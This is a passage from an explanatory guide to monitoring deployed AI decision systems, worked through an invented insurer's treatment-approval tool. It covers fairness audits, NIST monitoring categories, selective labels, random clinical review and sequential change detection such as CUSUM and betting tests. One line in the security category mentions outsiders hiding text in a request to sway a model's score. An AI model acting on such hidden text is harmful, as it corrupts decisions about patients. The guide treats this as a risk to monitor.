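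*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about different versions of such a scheme. The job seekers trusted research centres more than commercial companies. When asked directly what mattered, they put privacy risks first, but when choosing between described schemes, they gave more weight to the fairness goal and to payment. The survey doesn't show how many would answer in real life.

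Who states their ethnicity matters as much as how many people do. Suppose the tool refuses 300 of 1,000 requests from a minority group. If 60% of the approved patients state their ethnicity but only 30% of the refused ones do, the data will contain 420 approvals and 90 refusals. The refusal rate will appear to be 18% instead of 30%, and the group will seem to do better than average. Asking after the decision helps make consent free, but it also lets the decision influence who answers. He and colleagues leave open how large that effect is and suggest statistical corrections, which depend on assumptions about the people who did not answer.

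The method also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and do not collude. If the insurer and the university combine their shares, they can recover every patient's answer. The calculation uses the insurer's own record of its decisions. If the insurer records a refusal as "returned for further information", the result will be precise but wrong, so an auditor still needs to compare the recorded decisions with the letters that patients received.

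Differential privacy is an alternative that protects individuals by adding random noise to published figures. The noise has little effect on figures for large groups but can obscure those for small ones. The survey paper by He and colleagues cites tests in which fairness measures remained reliable for 1,000 people at a moderate privacy setting, while a setting ten times stricter required more than 5,000. Multiparty computation adds no noise, so it is better suited to a group with only a few hundred refusals.

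### The six NIST categories

The insurer's table follows a single request, so it leaves out problems that do not belong to any one case. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which the insurer can use to look for omissions. The examples here are invented:

- Functionality asks whether the system still works as intended. The share of refusals that are wrong belongs here.
- Operational monitoring asks whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure, for example how many hours a month the tool is offline.
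- Human factors cover how people and the system interact, including how often staff overrule it and whether patients understand the letters.
- Security asks whether outsiders can attack or misuse the system, perhaps by hiding text in a request to influence the score.
- Compliance asks whether the system follows the relevant laws and rules, such as a duty to give a reason for each refusal.
- Large-scale impacts are wide effects on people's lives. If several insurers refuse the same treatment, for instance, hospitals may stop offering it.

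The table has no measure for operations, security or compliance. The insurer should add at least one for each, even if it checks some of them only once a year.

The categories came from a literature review and three workshops. The NIST team began with 23 papers and a draft list produced partly with the help of three language models. It held the workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. It eventually reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into categories. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them.

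The report found gaps in most of the things the insurer needs. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods, agreed ways to set baselines and thresholds, and more cases with known correct answers. They also complained that logs were scattered across systems. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." These comments are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they don't show how common each problem is, because participants came by invitation or through the consortium, and the team worked from notes without recordings.

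### What to record for each case

Scattered logs are a problem for the insurer too. The provider's servers may hold the score, the claims department the decision, and the complaints team the appeal, while evidence of the patient's later health arrives in a hospital bill. To connect them, the insurer needs one case number that stays with the request throughout, and a record like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
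|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2, refusal line at 60 | The insurer mixes results from different versions |
| Inputs, as the tool received them | Glucose 7, no unit given | Nobody can reconstruct the decision after someone corrects the file |
| Score and decision | 57, refused | Near misses look the same as clear refusals |
| Override | Nurse approved on 3 March | The insurer cannot count how often staff disagree |
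| Reason | Clinic had sent the result in a different unit | One cause behind 40 overrides looks like 40 separate mistakes |
| Later outcome | Treatment began on 20 March, no complications | The insurer never learns whether the nurse was right |

The claims system must keep the original decision when it records an override. If it stores only the final status, this case will appear as an ordinary approval, and the figures will omit the tool's mistake.

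A fault in one part of a system often becomes visible only in another, but Naveed and colleagues found no source among their 94 that monitored an entire system, from incoming data to the effect on users. Connecting several data sources correctly was one of the main tasks in the monitoring project at InfoJobs, which took about five months of a data scientist's time.

The records also create a privacy risk because they contain medical histories. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify someone even after names are removed. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The insurer could keep complete files for the random review sample and for appeals, and reduce other records to coded fields after a few months. It would then have fewer complete files to examine if someone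 discovered a fault a year later, so the board should weigh that loss against the privacy risk when it sets the period.

Cost is a more serious objection to the clinical review than to the records. A year's 240,000 short records take up little storage space, but reviewing 80 files a month takes about 27 hours if a clinician needs 20 minutes for each. Workshop participants told NIST that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. An insurer with little money should keep the clinical review and drop some of the score charts, which cannot show whether a refusal was right.

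Even perfect case records omit people who never became cases. A patient may abandon the online form, or doctors may stop requesting a treatment, as with the back-pain programme. The insurer can estimate these losses by counting unfinished forms and comparing requests with membership. If it has 400,000 members, 20,000 requests a month is 50 per 1,000 members. A drop to 40 in one region would be worth investigating, especially if the refusal rate there also fell, because doctors may have stopped sending the requests most likely to be refused.

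### Systems missing from the inventory

An organisation can monitor only the systems it knows it has. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 58 agencies took part in the 2025 exercise. Nineteen reported a total of 86 tools, and the other 39 reported none.

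An agency has to report a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, makes or assists decisions about policy, and materially affects the public. An agency that reports nothing may have no such tools, or it may have read "materially" narrowly. Similarly, the total may have risen from 55 tools the year before because agencies bought more tools or because they became better at reporting them. One way to tell is to look for tools that were first reported this year but were already in use the year before.

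The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised the city's AI governance in a 2023 audit. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes his office's follow-up in August 2026. As of April, the city still had no complete inventory. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. It also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns, which could have revealed tools that agencies had left out. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The city responded that its latest report included a record number of tools and that it was reviewing the recommendations.

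New York State has a separate inventory with similar problems. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), an investigation for the news site New York Focus, reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed any programs, 19 in all. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but omitted the facial recognition system it has used since 2010. Contract records showed that the State Police used Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but the State Police had not listed it and only one other agency had. Agencies can ask the state to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons, so a missing tool does not prove that an agency failed to report it. The state's technology office had not independently validated the entries.

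A tool can be on the list without anyone measuring its mistakes. New York City's entry for a child-welfare model describes the training data and how the model helps staff choose about 3,000 of 50,000 investigations a year for extra review. It also lists policy changes as one reason the agency retrained the model, but it gives no error rate.

Zou found the gaps in the state's list by comparing it with contracts and public announcements. The insurer can compare its own list with its software invoices. It might find that the complaints team uses a program to decide which appeals to read first. That program would be a second automated system, and it would influence the appeals figures that the insurer uses to check the first system.

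## Obtain outcomes that are late, missing or changed by the decision

The last field in the insurer's case record, the later outcome, is the hardest to fill. A patient who was denied treatment by the tool yesterday has not yet had time to get worse. If she does get worse in the spring, the insurer won't know whether the treatment would have helped, because she never had it. A decision can also change the outcome used to judge it. If a hospital's model correctly predicts that a patient is in danger and a nurse acts on the warning, the patient may stay well, and the prediction will look wrong.

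Waiting solves only the problem of late outcomes. It cannot show what would have happened to the refused patient with treatment, or to the hospital patient without the nurse.

### Late outcomes

At baseline, 2% of refused patients have an emergency admission within 90 days, or 80 of each month's 4,000. Suppose half of those admissions happen in the first 30 days. If the insurer compares a group followed for 30 days with groups followed for 90, the newest group will seem to have half the admission rate even when nothing has changed. The insurer should compare groups after the same length of time, with 40 admissions as the baseline at 30 days.

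The 30-day count is an early proxy, a measure that arrives sooner than the outcome and usually moves with it. It is available 60 days earlier, but it is smaller and so proportionally noisier. Random variation typically moves it by about 6 either way, so 50 admissions instead of 40 could be due to chance.

A proxy is also useful only while its relationship with the outcome stays the same. Suppose the insurer opens a nurse helpline that postpones admissions by a few weeks without preventing them. The 30-day count falls, but the 90-day count does not. The insurer therefore has to keep collecting the 90-day count and check every few months that about half of the admissions still come in the first 30 days.

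### Estimating accuracy from the tool's own confidence

Some tools give each decision a probability of being correct. The insurer could average those probabilities to estimate accuracy the same day, without having clinicians review any files. Dolin and colleagues list estimates based on a model's own uncertainty among the research directions for monitoring when few outcomes are known.

For $n$ refusals, the estimated share that are right is

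$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i),$$

where $c(x_i)$ is the tool's stated probability that refusing request $x_i$ is correct. Suppose the tool gives 95% for 3,000 of its monthly refusals and 75% for the other 1,000, and that both figures are accurate. The average is 90%, which agrees with the clinicians' finding that 10% of refusals are wrong. If the mix of requests changes so that each group contains 2,000 refusals, the estimate falls to 85%. That is correct too, as long as the tool is still right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other.

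Now suppose the requests stay the same, but a new clinical guideline makes 400 previously correct refusals wrong. Wrong refusals double to 800, or 20%. The tool's calculation does not include the new guideline, so its probabilities don't change and the estimate stays at 90% right. No formula that uses only the requests and the tool can detect this kind of concept drift.

The average can still give a quick warning that the tool is receiving harder cases, as long as the clinicians keep checking that refusals with a stated probability of 95% are right 95% of the time.

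### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Selective labels are outcomes that people see only when the system decides a case one way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the example of bail, in which a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have failed to return. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors choose which patients get the definitive test for a disease, so a study of only those patients can give a wrong estimate of how well a cheaper test works for everyone.

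Outcomes are missing for refusals but not for approvals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. He could check whether borrowers repaid loans that officers approved and the system would have refused, but he had no repayment data for loans that officers refused and the system would have approved.

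The insurer would face this gap if it considered a new version of the tool that approved 1,000 of the requests the current version refuses each month. The new version could make anywhere from 1,000 fewer mistakes, if all those requests deserved approval, to 1,000 more, if none did, and past outcomes cannot narrow that range.

Refused cases might not have turned out like approved cases with the same recorded details, because the decision-maker, for example a judge, may have noticed something that nobody wrote down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), which cites Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 work on bail, warns that ignoring such factors makes evaluations misleading. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates if the recorded details account for any link between who was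 selected and how the case would turn out, and if every kind of case had some chance of selection. It gives only a range when the decision-maker saw more than the record contains.

With a fully automated tool, the insurer can know every input behind a decision, so hidden factors matter less. But a fixed refusal line completely violates the other assumption. If the line is at 60, a request that scores 57 has no chance of approval, however many such requests arrive. Human decisions have a milder form of the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases experts find easy to refuse never appear among the known outcomes.

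Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 while a strict one releases 80. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 10 that the algorithm rates as riskiest, counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to return, and compares that count with the strict judge's. Every outcome is available because the lenient judge released all 90. The insurer could do the same with its staff's old decisions, but once a single tool decides every request, there is no longer a more lenient decision-maker whose cases could supply the missing outcomes.

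### Random review of refusals

The clinicians' monthly review supplies assessments that a court could not get, because a clinician can judge a refused request without waiting to see what happens to the patient. If the insurer picks the files at random, these assessments give an unbiased estimate of how the clinicians would judge all refusals.

The cost depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a true share $p$ and $n$ reviews, the 95% margin of error is roughly

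$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $n = 80$, the margin is about 6.6 percentage points. A month in which clinicians find 8 wrong refusals is therefore compatible with a true share of anything from about 3% to 17%, and the formula is only approximate for counts this small. Rearranging it gives the number of reviews needed for a margin of 2 points:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.02^2} \approx 865.$$

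That many reviews would take clinicians about 288 hours a month, up from 27. If the insurer pooled its ordinary reviews instead, it would need 11 months to reach that number.

The insurer should hide the tool's decisions from the clinicians, as it does when it tests its staff, and mix in some approved files so that they cannot guess what the tool decided. It should also have two clinicians read some of the files independently, because a margin of 2 points means little if the two disagree about one file in ten.

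The sample doesn't have to give every refusal the same chance of review, as long as the insurer knows each chance and none is zero. Suppose 800 refusals a month fall just below the line and the other 3,200 are clear. The insurer wants to know more about the near misses, so clinicians read 40 files from each group. They find 12 wrong refusals among the near misses and 2 among the clear ones. Counting every file equally gives 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, which is too high because near misses are overrepresented in the sample.

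The insurer corrects this by weighting each file by one divided by its chance of review. A near miss had a 1 in 20 chance and counts as 20 refusals, while a clear refusal had a 1 in 80 chance and counts as 80:

$$12 \times 20 + 2 \times 80 = 400 \text{ wrong refusals, or } 10\%.$$

Large weights let a single case change the estimate a lot. One more mistake among the clear refusals would raise the result to 12%. If staff choose which files to reopen because something looks odd, nobody knows each file's chance of being chosen, so the correction is guesswork.

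### Why successful appeals cannot replace random review

The insurer can count appeals at no extra cost, and each one ends in a ruling on whether the refusal was wrong. But patients choose which refusals to appeal, so appeals don't give a reliable error rate for all refusals. At baseline, the insurer receives 240 appeals a month, and 100 (42%) succeed. Applying that percentage to all 4,000 monthly refusals would suggest that the tool wrongly refuses nearly 1,700 requests a month, about four times the clinicians' estimate. Dividing the 100 successful appeals by all 4,000 refusals would give an error rate of 2.5%, a quarter of the clinicians' estimate.

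Even if every appeal is decided correctly, appeals alone show only that between 100 and 3,860 refusals were wrong, because nobody has examined the 3,760 that patients did not appeal.

Changes in the success rate are no more reliable. Suppose the insurer makes the appeal form longer, and only patients with strong cases finish it. If 60 out of 80 appeals then succeed, the rate has risen to 75% even though the tool is as accurate as before.

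Real figures have the same gap. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, a brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans within the public insurance programme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all refusals. That share is worrying, but it doesn't show whether the 88.5% of refusals that nobody appealed were correct.

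KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes. Medicare Advantage insurers may have been wrong more often when they refused requests, or their members may have appealed only when they had stronger cases. Reviewing a random sample of all refusals in both markets could help distinguish these explanations.

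### Approving a few refused requests

A clinical review can show that the tool misapplied the criteria, but not that the criteria were wrong. If the insurer's criteria exclude everyone under 40 from a back-pain programme, the clinicians will keep confirming those refusals, and no records will show whether younger patients would have benefited.

To find out, the insurer could approve a random 1% of the requests that the tool would refuse, or 40 a month, and track the health of both these patients and the ones refused. Because approval is random, any difference between the two groups larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. At an average of €2,000 per treatment, this would cost €80,000 a month, or 20 cents for each of the insurer's 400,000 members.

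Sample size may be a bigger obstacle than money. After a year, the insurer would have approved 480 such requests. At the baseline rate of 2%, about 10 of those patients would have an emergency admission within 90 days if treatment made no difference, and about 5 if it halved the risk. Chance could easily hide or produce a gap that small. The insurer would do better to measure a more common outcome, such as whether patients were back at work, and to concentrate on a few treatments.

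*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how to balance the losses from such learning against its later benefit. In the simplest case, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, because there is less left to learn. But an insurer that monitors for change has a reason not to let the share fall to zero, because a back-pain programme that did little in 2024 may work well after the clinics redesign it.

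### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to return within 30 days of going home. Without further help, 40 of them would return. The hospital books early follow-up appointments for all 100, which prevents half of those returns, so only 20 come back. Anyone who compares the flags with the outcomes will conclude that the model was right about 20 patients when it was right about 40, and this error grows as the appointments prevent more returns.

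A simple remedy is to judge the model only on patients who received no extra treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work even though those patients are not typical. The monitor has to compare patients with the same predicted risk, because an overall error rate would move whenever clinicians treated a different mix of people. One of two further conditions must also hold:

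- Among patients with the same prediction and other recorded details, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.
- Clinicians do respond to something unrecorded, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really do return 30% of the time without treatment, while the untreated ones return only 25% of the time because clinicians treat those who look frail. If the untreated figure later rises to 35%, the true figure has risen to 40%. The monitor has the level wrong and the change right.

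When clinicians trust the model, the method can take longer to detect a change in risk. In one set of simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than in simulations where clinicians ignored the model, because so few of those patients remained untreated. When risks changed at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference. In another simulation, the chance of detection fell by 30% when clinicians changed whom they treated at the same time as the patients' risk changed.

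The researchers also simulated monitoring a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using real records from 2,434 past patients. The method raised an alarm in late 2020 over a change that seemed to have begun in May, during the pandemic. It assumes that outcomes arrive immediately, so a hospital that has to wait 30 days for each outcome would get the alarm later.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Each procedure pairs one of three things to check with one of two sources of data. In one source, clinicians choose who gets a follow-up appointment. In the other, appointments are assigned at random, with known probabilities that may favour the recommended option. The predictive values in the table are the shares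 of high-risk and low-risk predictions that turn out to be right.

| What the procedure checks | Assumptions if clinicians choose | Assumptions if chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a set level | Conditional exchangeability, and some chance of either option for every patient | Some chance of either option for every patient |
| Predictive values stay above a set level in each chosen group | The same | The same |
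| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any group | Conditional exchangeability | None |

The checks on predictive values use the same weighting as the insurer's review, so a patient who had a 10% chance of an appointment and received one counts ten times. If clinicians choose who gets an appointment, the hospital has to run a preliminary study to estimate those chances. Allocating appointments by chance makes the assumption in the right-hand column true by design. The assumptions in the middle column are harder to defend because nobody can verify them from the data. An accurate model also gives clinicians less reason to depart from its advice, which makes it less likely that every patient has some chance of either option.

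The comparison used 12 simulated settings that differed in which option's outcomes changed, which patients the change affected and how large it was. All the procedures used sequential tests, which can raise an alarm after any patient, and limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 time points.

A procedure that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because the model's release had already made the predictions look worse. In some other settings, it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that adjusted for treatment, the check for overly extreme risks consistently had the best chance of detecting the change.

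Assigning treatment at random sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were fewer when clinicians chose the treatment, and slowed it down when the change affected patients without them. It made little difference to the check on extreme risks, so Feng and colleagues consider that check, run on ordinary clinical data, a reasonable choice for this model. However, an alarm from this check is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model has got worse or that its predictions were never accurate for some small group.

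These results come from one simulated hospital where clinicians follow the model closely. A hospital whose clinicians often ignore the model would need to rerun the simulations with its own treatment rates before choosing a procedure.

### The objection to random decisions

Random approval gives a treatment to one patient and refuses it to another with an equally strong case. A hospital that assigns follow-up appointments at random may also withhold care that would have kept someone out of hospital. The patients who go without are unlikely to think that better monitoring justifies this, and they may never have agreed to take part.

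The insurer can meet much of the objection by approving some requests at random but never refusing any at random. No patient then loses a treatment that the tool would have approved. Patients approved at random can still decline the treatment, and their own doctors asked for it. Other members bear the cost, which is small at 20 cents a month. But an unnecessary operation can injure someone, so clinicians should first remove dangerous treatments from the draw. The insurer then learns nothing about those treatments, and it should say so when it reports the results.

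Withholding care at random needs a stronger justification. Medical trials usually rely on uncertainty about which option is better, as well as consent and independent ethical review. A hospital that already believes follow-up appointments help doesn't have that uncertainty, and it might gain little from randomising, based on Feng and colleagues' simulations.

Another reply is to randomise the advice and leave every decision to a human expert. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which chance determines whether the expert sees the AI system's recommendation. Despite the missing outcomes, the trial can show exactly how much the recommendation improves or worsens the experts' decisions, but it gives only a range for how the system would perform alone. The insurer could use this method for the 1,000 decisions a month that staff read, but not for the other 19,000. If the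 advice is good, some patients whose reviewers don't see it would still be worse off.

Avoiding all randomisation also harms people, because appeals leave about 300 wrong refusals a month uncorrected. Random review is the easiest method to defend because it takes nothing away from anyone, and the insurer can reverse any wrong refusals the clinicians find. The insurer should reserve random approval for questions that clinicians cannot answer by reading a file, such as whether the back-pain programme would help patients under 40.

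## Detect a change without drowning in false alarms

Suppose the tool never changes, and every week an analyst tests whether the share of refusals that are wrong has risen. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which sounds safe. But over a year of 52 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%,$$

and the insurer should expect two or three. After a few investigations that find nothing, staff will probably start to ignore the alarms, including the one that matters.

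Repeated tests still raise too many false alarms when they use overlapping data. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied monitoring in which one language model scores another's answers. A common practice is to rerun a significance test at the 5% level on the latest scores each time a new one arrives. In Li's experiments, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

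### The trade between false alarms and delay

The analyst could run each weekly test at a significance level of about 0.1% instead of 5%, which would keep the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%. But a real decline would then have to be much larger, or last much longer, before anyone noticed it.

A monitor's false-alarm rate means little without its detection delay, because a monitor that never signals never raises a false alarm. Lowering one figure usually raises the other, so a supplier who quotes only one has left out the tradeoff.

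The weekly test is also limited to that week's reviewed files, about 20, so eight slightly bad weeks in a row trigger no alarm if no single week is bad enough. A better method would combine the results across weeks.

### CUSUM on the insurer's reviews

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does this. The insurer first picks two error rates to tell apart: the baseline, where 10% of refusals are wrong, and a rate high enough to act on, here 15%. It then scores each file in the clinicians' random review by how much more or less likely the verdict would be at 15% than at 10%.

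- A wrong refusal is 1.5 times as likely at 15% as at 10%, so it adds $\ln(0.15/0.10) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$.
- A correct refusal is slightly less likely at 15%, so it adds $\ln(0.85/0.90) \approx -0.057$.

After each file, the insurer updates the sum:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + s_n),$$

where $s_n$ is the score of the latest file. The sum never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 5.

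If the first four refusals are judged correct, wrong, correct and wrong, the sum after each verdict is 0, 0.405, 0.348 and 0.753. About seven correct refusals cancel out one wrong one. When 10% of refusals are wrong, a typical month has 8 wrong and 72 correct ones, which would lower the sum by 0.87, so it stays near zero. When 15% are wrong, a typical month has 12 wrong and 68 correct ones, which raise the sum by 0.98. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a good record from two years ago cannot offset a bad one now.

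Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s gives an approximation for both error figures. For a threshold $h$,

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{\mu_1}, \qquad \text{time between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{|\mu_0|},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average scores per file at 15% and 10%:

$$\mu_1 = 0.15 \times 0.4055 - 0.85 \times 0.0572 \approx 0.0122,$$
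$$\mu_0 = 0.10 \times 0.4055 - 0.90 \times 0.0572 \approx -0.0109.$$

With $h = 5$, the average delay is about 330 reviews, or four months at 80 reviews a month. The average time between false alarms is about 13,000 reviews, or nearly 14 years. The approximation ignores how far the sum jumps past 5 when it crosses. Correcting for that raises the figures to roughly 340 and 15,500 reviews, which changes little in practice. The insurer also has to add to the delay the weeks that clinicians take to reach a verdict.

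| Threshold | Average delay at 15% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 3.1 months | 4.7 years |
| 5 | 4.1 months | 13.6 years |
| 6 | 5.1 months | 38 years |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by a month and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. At 15%, the tool wrongly refuses 200 more patients a month than at baseline, so raising the threshold from 3 to 5 means about 400 more patients are wrongly refused before the alarm. If an investigation takes a few days of someone's time, 3 is the better threshold, because it leads to only one needless investigation every 18 months. A threshold of 5 may be worth the longer delay if an alarm means switching the tool off.

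Doubling the reviews to 160 a month halves the delay to about two months, but it also halves the time between false alarms, to just under seven years. The insurer could restore the 13.6 years between false alarms by raising the threshold to about 5.7, which would make the delay 2.4 months. With that threshold, the extra 27 hours of clinicians' time a month would shorten the delay by 1.7 months and spare about 340 patients a wrong refusal each time the tool got worse by this much.

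CUSUM also catches a decline sooner than pooling reviews by quarter. The quarterly check that triggers an investigation at 31 wrong refusals in 240 gives a false alarm about once in three years and takes 3.6 months on average to catch a decline that begins on the first day of a quarter. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate takes about 2.7 months, whenever the decline begins.

The method depends heavily on the two values chosen at the start. The average delay is about 1,400 reviews, or a year and a half, if the true share rises only to 12%, but about 130 reviews if it rises to 20%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that another detector's expected delay also falls as the harm from the change grows.

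An error in the baseline is a bigger problem. If 11% of refusals were already wrong at release but the insurer, by chance, measured 10% in its test, false alarms would come every 3,600 reviews instead of every 13,000. The insurer should therefore spend more clinicians' time measuring the baseline than on a typical month of monitoring.

### Tests that allow constant checking

CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen on average. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review of detection methods, also describes limits on the probability of a false alarm by a chosen date or over the life of the monitor. A test built from bets can meet a lifetime limit.

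Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that more than 10% of refusals are wrong. Each wrong refusal multiplies her stake by 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944. If exactly 10% are wrong, her average multiplier is

$$0.10 \times 1.5 + 0.90 \times 0.944 = 1,$$

so the game is fair. If fewer are wrong, she loses on average. She can get rich only by luck or because the tool has become worse.

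Now suppose that 1,000 such gamblers play a fair game, and each stops on reaching €20. Their average stake has to remain €1, so together they hold €1,000 on average, and on average no more than 50 of them can have €20. The chance of ever reaching €20 in a fair game is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts and however often anyone looks. This is Ville's inequality, which in general form is

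$$P(\text{the stake ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value and the running stake an e-process. If the game is exactly fair, the stake is also a martingale. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same rule to monitor a model's predicted probabilities, with an alarm at $1/\alpha$. The gambler may change her bets as she learns, but only if she chooses each one before seeing the next file.

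Here is an invented run in which the tool has started to decline:

| Month | Wrong refusals among 80 | Multiplier for the month | Stake at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.66 | €0.66 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.66 | €1.77 |
| 3 | 13 | 4.23 | €7.47 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.68 | €12.52 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.66 | €33.32 |

The alarm sounds in the fifth month, although no month had more than 13 wrong refusals.

A single long bet is slow to detect a late change because the gambler loses money while the tool works well. After two years with 8 wrong refusals a month, she would have less than a billionth of a euro. If the share of wrong refusals then rose to 15%, she would need another two years to reach €20.

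CUSUM gives the gambler a fresh euro to restart with each time her stake drops below €1. Its scores are the logarithms of her multipliers, so a threshold of 5 corresponds to a stake of €148. With unlimited fresh euros, she will eventually reach any target by luck, so the lifetime guarantee no longer holds. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* warns that users of restarted e-processes cannot simply assume the guarantee holds.

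Restarted tests still have a weaker guarantee. If a monitor begins a new 5% test at every step, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 steps, according to a result Gary Lorden published in 1971. Restarting is still the better choice for an insurer that wants to catch a decline in the tool's third year. The single bet suits a short trial, such as the first six months after release, in which a false alarm would do a lot of harm.

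Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms can delay detection only slightly. In the *What Changed?* (2026) benchmark, the detector DDM had a false-alarm rate of 65%, while a betting test raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes. The betting test's guarantee covers only the period up to the first alarm, so a team that resets the test after each alarm has to divide its error budget among the restarts.

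### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes in the data are harmless, and an alarm for each would waste the insurer's time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, regardless of how its inputs have changed.

They use a confidence sequence, a range for the true error rate that is recalculated after each case, with a limit on the probability that it ever excludes the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at any single check, and the chance that it misses at least once grows with each further check. In betting terms, the range contains every error rate against which the gambler has not yet reached €20. After month 5 in the table above, it no longer contains 10%.

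The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is the lower end of the range for the current error rate, $U_0$ is an upper limit on the error rate before release, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. This allows for uncertainty about the baseline, which CUSUM ignores.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits by giving it distorted images. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did serious harm, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person, so appearance was a poor guide to which shifts mattered. In a test with fogged photographs, only the thickest fog reliably set off the alarm.

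This caution makes small changes slow to detect. In one of their simulations, 1,000 cases from before release gave an upper limit about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a similar margin and a tolerance of 2 points, the insurer would have to show that more than 14.5% of refusals were wrong. If the true share were 15%, that would take roughly 30,000 reviews, or about 31 years. The method suits large declines, or systems whose outcomes can be found cheaply and in large numbers.

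When error rates vary over time, the test applies to the average since monitoring began, which delays the alarm further. If the error rate was 10% for two years and then rose to 15%, the average would take 16 months to rise above 12%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shortens the delay by adding cheap, unreliable labels to the few good ones. Suppose a second model checks all 4,000 refusals and marks 6% as wrong. On the 80 files that clinicians also read, the model marks 5% as wrong and the clinicians mark 10%. The insurer adds the 5-point difference to the 6% and estimates that 11% of all refusals are wrong. Even a poor second model doesn't bias the estimate, because the clinicians' labels correct for its errors.

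In Zhang and colleagues' image test, with one true label and 15 cheap ones at each step, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method that combined both kinds of label raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. A method with no true labels never raised it. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the combined method and 530 with true labels alone. Combining the labels therefore shortened the delay by roughly 10% to 20%. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, so an insurer that wanted a 5% chance would wait longer for an alarm.

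### Conformal martingales

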